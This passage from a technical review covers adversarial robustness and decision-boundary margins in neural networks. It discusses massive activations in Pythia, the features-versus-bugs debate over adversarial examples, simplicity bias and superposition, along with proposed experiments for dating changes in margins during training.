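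*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) reports that massive activations appeared in Pythia 410M and 6.9B around step 1,000, within the first 1% of training. In *Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training*, Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues (2025) tracked the ratio of the largest activation to the median in nine Pythia models. None had massive activations at initialisation. In the middle layers, the ratio generally grew logarithmically until the end of training. In the first and last few layers, it peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined.

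The two groups also may not mean the same thing by "massive activation." Sun and colleagues found massive activations at only a few tokens, such as the first token or a full stop, and distinguished them from outlier features, which are coordinates that are large at most tokens. Fahradyan and colleagues found large values at every token in Pythia, which sounds closer to an outlier feature. Their argument depends on large values at every token, because feed-forward layers process each token separately, so a huge value at the first token can't directly move the others away from their thresholds. LLaMA2 doesn't have large values at every token, so it would be a good test of the argument, and Fahradyan and colleagues propose studying such models.

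### Setting the large activations to zero

Fahradyan and colleagues set the largest activations in trained networks to zero and compared the result with zeroing the same number of random ones. They did this because three curves changing together during training doesn't show that one causes another. ViT Tiny is a transformer that classifies CIFAR-10 images, and GPT is a small model trained on Shakespeare. Consistency is the share of predictions that stay the same under attack, whether right or wrong.

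| Model | Activations set to zero | Accuracy | Consistency | Local complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT Tiny | None | 71.88% | 39.84% | 47.55 |
| ViT Tiny | Top 4 | 59.38% | 21.88% | 61.97 |
| ViT Tiny | Random 4 | 71.72% | 38.75% | 47.20 |
| GPT | None | 63.48% | 59.38% | 11.65 |
| GPT | Top 4 | 25.98% | 1.95% | 43.09 |
| GPT | Random 4 | 63.67% | 57.30% | 11.62 |
| Pythia 160M | None | 41.21% | 6.64% | 2,483.28 |
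| Pythia 160M | Top 6 | 21.09% | 0.98% | 3,255.83 |
| Pythia 160M | Random 6 | 40.55% | 6.05% | 2,517.70 |

The random rows show that the largest activations matter far more than typical ones. They don't show that local complexity is the reason, because zeroing the top activations also reduced the GPT's accuracy by more than half and Pythia's by almost half. A damaged model may make less decisive predictions, which an attack can flip more easily however many neurons switch nearby. The group chose consistency because the loss of accuracy makes adversarial accuracy hard to interpret, but consistency has the same problem.

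Pythia's result is the weakest of the three. The attack changed 93% of the intact model's predictions, so consistency had little room to fall after the removal. The percentages fit whole numbers out of 512, which would mean that the attack left 34 predictions unchanged in the intact model and 5 in the altered one. Adversarial accuracy can't exceed consistency, so the intact model was barely robust at the ε in this test.

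A better comparison would use models that never develop massive activations. Sun and colleagues found that models trained with explicit bias vectors in their attention layers do not develop them. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that the size of massive activations varies largely independently of perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Researchers could therefore train models that predict equally well but differ in the size of their largest activations, and compare their margins. For now, the causal claim rests on one recent preprint.

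### A boundary that forms and then breaks up

A more direct way to follow the boundary is to fix a line in embedding space and record where along it the prediction changes. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) does this with small transformers and an invented language. The language's vocabulary included four categories, M, N, P and Q, of 50 tokens each. An M token was always followed by an N token, and a P token by a Q token, in any combination.

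At each checkpoint they averaged the embeddings of the M tokens and those of the P tokens, then took 200 points on the line between the two averages. They replaced a token in 128 sequences with each point and compared the total probability of all N tokens with that of all Q tokens. These totals are equal at a boundary between categories, rather than between two single tokens.

| Layers and embedding size | Boundary visible by | Later change |
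|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, 8 numbers | 550 updates | Stable to 5,000 updates, when training ended |
| 4 layers, 32 numbers | 400 updates | Weakened by 500,000 updates |
| 4 layers, 128 numbers | 300 updates | Damaged by 76,000 updates, later destroyed |

The training set had 8,000 sequences and each update used 64, so the largest model's boundary appeared within three passes through the data and was damaged after about 600. Eventually even the average M embedding stopped leading to an N token, although real M tokens still did with high probability. Wang and colleagues conclude that training first organises the whole space, including its empty parts, and later adjusts only the places where real tokens lie, as the model memorises particular sequences.

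The position of the averages may also have contributed to the breakdown. If 50 embeddings of equal length point in unrelated directions, their average has only 14% of that length and lies far from all of them. This is possible in 128 dimensions but not in 8. The experiment therefore shows that the boundary between the categories vanished, but not how close it came to any real token. Measuring the margin around each token at the same checkpoints would show this.

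A language model probably has to be close to a decision boundary at some token positions. After "she poured a cup of", both "tea" and "coffee" are reasonable, so a good model should give them similar scores. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) measured margins in hidden-state space on Wikipedia text. Larger models had more positions very far from a boundary, but the share close to one stayed the same, which the paper attributes to real ambiguity in language. Longer pretraining may also leave these margins small, so averaging adversarial accuracy over all positions could hide robustness gains at positions where only one continuation makes sense.

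### Changes to the weights and to real text

Language models can become more sensitive to changes in their weights as pretraining continues. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the weights of small models pretrained on 4 billion to 128 billion tokens. The same amount of noise damaged predictions more in models pretrained on more tokens. So did fine-tuning, which continues training on a narrower task, when the learning rate was fixed. An OLMo-1B checkpoint trained on 2.3 trillion tokens also did better after instruction tuning than the one trained on 3 trillion. These findings are compatible with the Pythia result, since a model can become less sensitive to changes in its inputs while becoming more sensitive to changes in its weights.

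Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, found that the optimiser also matters. They measured each prediction's margin-to-spread ratio, which is the correct token's logit minus the average wrong logit, divided by the standard deviation of the wrong logits. Multiplying all the logits by ten doesn't change this ratio. When training data were scarce, models trained with Muon, a recent optimiser, had higher ratios and were better for later fine-tuning than models trained with AdamW, a version of Adam. Both results reversed when data were plentiful, even though Muon always reached the lower pretraining loss.

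The ratio is a poor measure of the distance to a boundary because that distance depends on the highest competing logit. If the correct logit is 10, one competitor is 9.9, and 50,000 others are spread around 0 with a standard deviation of 1, the ratio is about 10, but the top two logits are only 0.1 from a tie.

Tests with real text avoid vectors that match no token. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) replaced input tokens in GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 models and found that substitutions chosen using gradients did more harm than the same number of random ones. Their six "checkpoints" are separate released models, so comparing them doesn't show how robustness changes during training.

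*Broken Tokens?* (2025) compares stages of training using text split into single characters instead of the usual tokens. The pretrained OLMo2 and Llama-3.1 models couldn't continue such text sensibly. In the OLMo2 family, much of the improvement came after pretraining, during supervised fine-tuning, when the model learns from example answers. Splitting text into characters preserves its meaning but changes the input too much to fall within a small distance ε of the original embeddings.

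## Whether a nearby boundary shows that a feature has been learned

The frequency and low-pass interventions of Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues support a link between features and nearby boundaries. But "the network has learned a feature" can mean three different things, so a boundary moving closer to an image in some direction may not show that the network has just learned a feature there.

1. The network represents the feature, so a simple decoder can read it from a hidden layer.
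2. The network's answer depends on the feature, so exchanging the feature between images changes some answers.
3. The boundary is close along the feature, so a small change in that direction flips the answer.

A tiny network shows that one of these claims can be true while another is false. Its hidden layer copies three inputs, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and its score is x₁ + 10x₃. A positive score means the first class. The two classes are equally common.

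| Input | Value in the two classes | Can a decoder read the class from it? | Accuracy after shuffling it between images | Distance to the boundary along it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 4 and −4 | Yes | 50% | 4 |
| x₂ | 1 and −1 | Yes | 100% | No boundary |
| x₃ | 0 and 0 | No | 100% | 0.4 |

The network represents x₂ but does not use it. Its outputs on the data depend entirely on x₁, yet the boundary is 4 units away along x₁. The nearest boundary point is almost exactly in the x₃ direction, and x₃ carries no information about the class. Without weight decay, ordinary training would leave the weight on x₃ unchanged.

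### Training on relabelled adversarial images

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that many adversarial perturbations exploit real features of the data. They define a feature as any function f that assigns a number to an input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust.

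Suppose an attacker may change any input of the tiny network by 2. For the first class, the scaled feature x₁/4 falls from 1 to 0.5 and remains useful, while x₂ falls from 1 to −1. So x₂ is a useful, non-robust feature, even though this network has no boundary along it. Whether a feature is useful and non-robust depends on the data and the allowed changes, not on whether a network uses it.

To test whether real networks use such features, the group ran the following experiment on CIFAR-10.

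1. Train a ResNet-50 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image, and use PGD to search for a change of ℓ2 length at most 0.5 that makes the network answer with the target.
3. Label the changed image with the target class. To a person, it looks like an ordinary image with the wrong label.
4. Train a new network on the changed images alone, and test it on unaltered images with their true labels.

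In one version the target was random. In the other it was always the next class in the list, so every cat was labeled "deer" and every deer "dog". The second version is the stricter test, because a network that learned only what people can see would call an unaltered cat a deer and score 0%. The group repeated both versions on Restricted ImageNet, which has nine broad classes, with changes of length up to 3.

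| Training images | Accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 test images | Accuracy on unaltered Restricted ImageNet test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The network trained with next-class targets gave unaltered CIFAR-10 images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label 16.2% of the time, compared with about 10% for random guessing. It had therefore learned more from the perturbations than from the visible objects.

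As a control, Ilyas and colleagues made the images with an adversarially trained network. Perturbations of this size seldom changed that network's answers, so they contained little information about the target class. A new network trained on the next-class images from this control gave the true label 5.8% of the time and the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

*Robust Feature Leakage* (Goh, 2019) measures a weakness in the random-target result. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attack can shift it by 0.1. Random relabelling removes the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves it 0.1 towards each target, which creates a faint correlation that a network can learn. Goh trained a linear classifier on ten robust features alone. After training on the random-target images, it scored 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set. He compares this with a total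 of 88%, but that is close to the Restricted ImageNet figure and the CIFAR-10 total was 63.3%, so leakage may matter more than he suggests. The next-class result doesn't have this problem, because the classifier scored 6.8%, below chance, after training on those images.

In another experiment, the group removed features from the training data. They replaced each training image with a different, randomly chosen one, which they altered until it produced the same response as the original in the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network. Ordinary training on the altered images gave 85.4% accuracy on the normal test set and 48.2% adversarial accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for training on the originals. Changing only the training images had moved the boundary away from many test images. When the group used an ordinarily trained network to make the altered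 images instead, adversarial accuracy was 0.8%.

None of this tests minimal perturbations directly. Paiton and colleagues' measurements suggest that a change of 0.5 is usually much larger than needed to reach an ordinary ResNet-50's nearest boundary. PGD uses the extra length to make the network more confident in the target, and may add features that a minimal perturbation doesn't contain.

### Perturbations without a usable feature

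Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed perturbations that fool one network but teach others nothing useful. His attack minimises

L(f, x, t) + average of L(f_i, x, y),

where f is the network under attack, t is the target class, y is the true class and the f_i are ten other networks trained from different initial weights. The first term pushes f towards the target. The second keeps the other networks on the correct answer, which discourages the attack from using any feature they share with f.

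Nakkiran tested the attack on ResNet18 networks and repeated the next-class experiment with the images it produced. The ℓ∞ limit was 8/255 and the ℓ2 limit was 2.5, five times the ℓ2 limit Ilyas and colleagues had used.

| Attack | Fools the original network | Fools a newly trained network | Retrained network gives the true label | Retrained network gives the shifted label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
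| PGD, ℓ∞ | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The same network therefore has both kinds of adversarial input within the same distance of its images, so we can't tell which kind a perturbation produces from its length. Even with the ordinary ℓ∞ attack, the new network learned more about the visible content than about the perturbations, whereas Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse with shorter ℓ2 perturbations. The amount of usable information in a perturbation evidently depends on the attack's settings.

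In the tiny network, x₃ behaves like one of Nakkiran's perturbations. If an attacker lowers x₃ for the first class, raises it for the second and swaps the labels, a new network trained on these inputs learns to use x₃, but it also learns the reverse of the true relationship between x₁ and the class. On unaltered inputs x₃ is zero again, so the network relies only on the reversed relationship and gets every answer wrong.

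Nakkiran also objects to the formal definition of a non-robust feature. He argues that for every robust feature, there is a non-robust one that agrees with it on all the data. For example, x₁ and x₁ + 10x₃ are equal on every input in the table, and the second counts as useful and non-robust although only x₁ is informative. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accept that their definition allows such mixtures. They point out that these mixtures cannot explain the result of the next-class experiment, because a network trained on them would fail on unaltered images.

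The group also says it claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, not all of them. On this view, repairing a network's other faults would not make it robust. The group sees Nakkiran's results as further evidence of a link between transfer and features, because the perturbations that failed to fool new networks also failed to teach them anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction, using "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit blind spots in one set of weights.

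Nakkiran's other example uses images that are entirely black or white, with pixel values near −1 or 1, noise of up to 0.1 per pixel and 10% label noise. A linear classifier can withstand any ℓ∞ change up to 0.9 on this task. A ResNet18 was trained on 10,000 images for 20 epochs, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changes of 0.01 were then enough to alter its predictions on almost all test images. The network was robust if training stopped after one epoch. Over the remaining epochs the boundary moved very close to the images, although brightness was the only feature to learn. Nakkiran attributes this to fitting the wrong labels, and Engstrom and colleagues note that standard networks stay robust on this task without label noise or overfitting.

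### Features without a nearby boundary

The opposite mismatch is also common. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) used artificial images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They froze a network and trained a single linear layer on its hidden activations to identify one of these features.

Random weights scramble an image but don't necessarily destroy the information in it, so the decoder could read much of that information before the network was trained. From the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet, an early image classifier, the decoder identified colour perfectly. On images of a large letter made of small copies of another letter, it identified either letter more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing.

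Hermann and Lampinen then trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify one feature while the others varied independently. Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable from the untrained network. The other features became harder to decode, though the decoder's accuracy on them stayed well above chance.

In another experiment, each of two features determined the label. When these were colour and shape, the decoder read colour almost perfectly from the trained AlexNet but shape much less well. In two layers, it read shape less well than before training. The networks were biased towards colour over shape and shape over texture, which matched the order of how readable the features were before training. In some cases, an easy feature suppressed a harder one that predicted the label better.

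These experiments compared untrained networks with the checkpoint that had the best validation accuracy, so they don't show when suppression happened. They also measured only what a decoder could extract. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), reports that the order in which features are learned also affects how they are represented, so a feature's strength in a trained network may partly reflect when the network learned it.

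Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested whether networks depend on a feature. In one of their datasets, each of the 50 coordinates alone determined the class. One cut along the first coordinate separated the classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternated in five slabs, so separating them took four cuts. They rotated the data randomly before training, so no feature lined up with a single input.

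Replacing a coordinate's values with values drawn independently of the label tests whether a trained network uses that coordinate. Doing this to the first coordinate reduced the network to chance performance, while doing it to all the others left its ability to separate the classes intact. The network therefore did not use the other 49 features, although each predicted the label perfectly. Its margin was also smaller than necessary, because some points lay only 0.1 from the boundary along the first coordinate, and a boundary that also used the other coordinates could have stayed farther from them. Networks still relied on the simple first coordinate when noise limited it to 95% accuracy and the complex coordinates remained perfectly predictive.

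The team found the same preference in images that showed either a handwritten 0 above a car or a handwritten 1 above a truck, where the networks relied on the digit alone. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports that longer training on such images didn't remove the preference, and gives some evidence that networks lose the features their random initial weights had provided. But Morwani, Batra and colleagues point out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) that the earlier demonstrations used partly artificial data because nobody had a general, rigorous definition of a feature. It is less certain how completely networks ignore features in ordinary photographs.

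### Interference between features

A hidden layer can represent more features than it has dimensions if the features' directions are not all at right angles. In this arrangement, called superposition, activating one feature also partly activates or suppresses others. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, propose that adversarial attacks exploit this interference.

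They begin with a linear network that maps an input x to a hidden state W_e x and reads class c from it along the direction w_c. The ℓ2 perturbation that most increases class k's lead over class j is

δ ∝ W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j).

Each input value, including those that are evidence for a third class, changes in proportion to how much its direction in the hidden layer overlaps with w_k − w_j.

For example, suppose each of four input values is the evidence for one class, and the true class is the one with the largest value. A two-dimensional hidden layer can assign the classes the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The input (1, 0.7, 0.2, 0.2) then has the hidden state (0.8, 0.5), and class 1 leads class 2 by 0.3. The formula gives a perturbation proportional to (−1, 1, 1, −1). Changing each value by 0.075 produces (0.925, 0.775, 0.275, 0.125), which has the hidden state (0.65, 0.65),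 so the two classes tie. The perturbation has length 0.15, and half its squared length comes from changes to the evidence for classes 3 and 4. Class 1 still has the most evidence at the tie, so a slightly longer step makes the network wrongly choose class 2.

With four hidden dimensions and perpendicular directions, the shortest perturbation would change only the first two values, to 0.85 each. Its length would be 0.21, and it would reach the boundary exactly where the true class changes.

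Stevinson and colleagues trained small networks of this kind. The perturbations that PGD found had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 with those given by the formula. In a linear network, this agreement is mainly a check on the attack, since the formula is the gradient of the lead. A better test was to remove the compression by using as many hidden dimensions as classes. In that case, 1,000 attempts produced no perturbation that changed the network's answer without changing the true class.

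The data also affected how networks arranged their features. When inputs varied independently, networks trained from different initial weights ended up with different arrangements, and only 5% of attacks transferred from one network to another. When all the inputs were strongly correlated, the arrangements were nearly identical and 98% of attacks transferred.

The group then trained vision transformers with a narrow layer before the output and measured how each perturbation changed the logits of classes other than the original and the target. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between these effects and the predicted interference was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional result is weaker evidence than it appears because accuracy was only 59%, compared with 89% for ten dimensions, and such a narrow layer gives an attack few directions to choose from.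 On CIFAR-100, the correlation was 0.61 with 20 dimensions and 0.34 with 100.

Ordinary regularisation had a similar effect without a narrow layer. When weight decay was raised from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variation in the representation fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to cause adversarial vulnerability but isn't always necessary.

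Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer increased superposition and, with one exception, vulnerability to attack. Adversarial training reduced both. These networks reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them, so they have no decision boundary.

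Gorton and Lewis could vary robustness but not superposition in a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They trained sparse autoencoders, which represent each activation using a few features, and these reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained networks more accurately. They take this as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training also makes networks drop fragile features, which would leave fewer features to share the space, so the reduced superposition could be a by-product of the change that made the networks robust.

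Gorton and Lewis also reinterpret the relabelling experiment. In their view, new networks can learn from perturbations because these contain interfering combinations of useful features. If so, the experiment shows that perturbations contain usable information, but not that each one isolates a particular fragile feature.

If this account is right, the direction of a perturbation depends on how a network arranges its features as well as which features it uses. Strong high-frequency content in a perturbation wouldn't by itself mean that the network uses high frequencies as evidence for the new class. The direction could also change during training without the network learning a new feature. For example, if training compressed the four-class network from four hidden dimensions to two, the distance to the boundary would fall from 0.21 to 0.15 and the perturbation would involve two more input values,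 but the network would still use the same four features.

### What a change in margin can date

Suppose a network's median margin in a high-frequency band is 4 at epoch 5 and 1 at epoch 20. Applying the epoch-20 perturbations to the epoch-5 checkpoint, as in the test for gradient masking, would show whether the network's predictions at those points had changed.

Even a confirmed change doesn't show when the feature first appeared in the hidden layers, which may have been before training. It also doesn't show when the network began to rely on the feature, because the boundary may still have been far away then. The fall in margin has at least four possible explanations, and each predicts different results in further tests.

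| Explanation | Effect of shuffling the band between test images | Change to training that should prevent the fall |
|---|---|---|
| The network began to use a feature in the band | Accuracy drops at epoch 20 but not at epoch 5 | Make the band uninformative |
| The network already used the feature, and the boundary shifted | Accuracy drops at both epochs | Make the band uninformative |
| The network memorised wrong labels | Little change at either epoch | Correct the labels |
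| Features came to share directions in a hidden layer | Similar change at both epochs | Widen the layer or reduce weight decay |

The shuffling test adapts Shah and colleagues' method to photographs by exchanging one frequency band between images. The frequencies in a photograph are related, so an exchange can lower accuracy simply by making the image look unnatural. Exchanging bands between images of the same class is a useful control because it disturbs the image similarly but keeps the class information. The extra loss of accuracy when the images come from different classes measures dependence on the feature.

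Changes to training give stronger evidence about causes, but each change requires a new run, and there may be more than one cause. For example, correcting the labels on Nakkiran's black and white images should keep the boundary away from them without changing their only feature.

Probing can show when a network starts to represent a feature. A researcher would train a decoder at every checkpoint, including the untrained one, and look for changes from its performance on the untrained network. To test whether the boundary depends on that representation, the researcher could then remove the decoder's direction from the hidden states, measure accuracy and margins again, and compare the results with those from removing a random direction. Superposition limits what this ablation can establish, because features can share a direction. In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (1, 0)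 deletes the evidence for both class 1 and class 3.

The relabelling experiment could also be repeated with perturbations from each checkpoint. If new networks learned nothing useful from the epoch-5 perturbations but classified unaltered images well after training on those from epoch 20, the later perturbations would contain usable features that the earlier ones lacked. The attacks would have to succeed equally often at both checkpoints. Otherwise, the more robust checkpoint would produce images with little information about the target class, as the adversarially trained network did in Ilyas and colleagues' control, even if both checkpoints relied on the same features.
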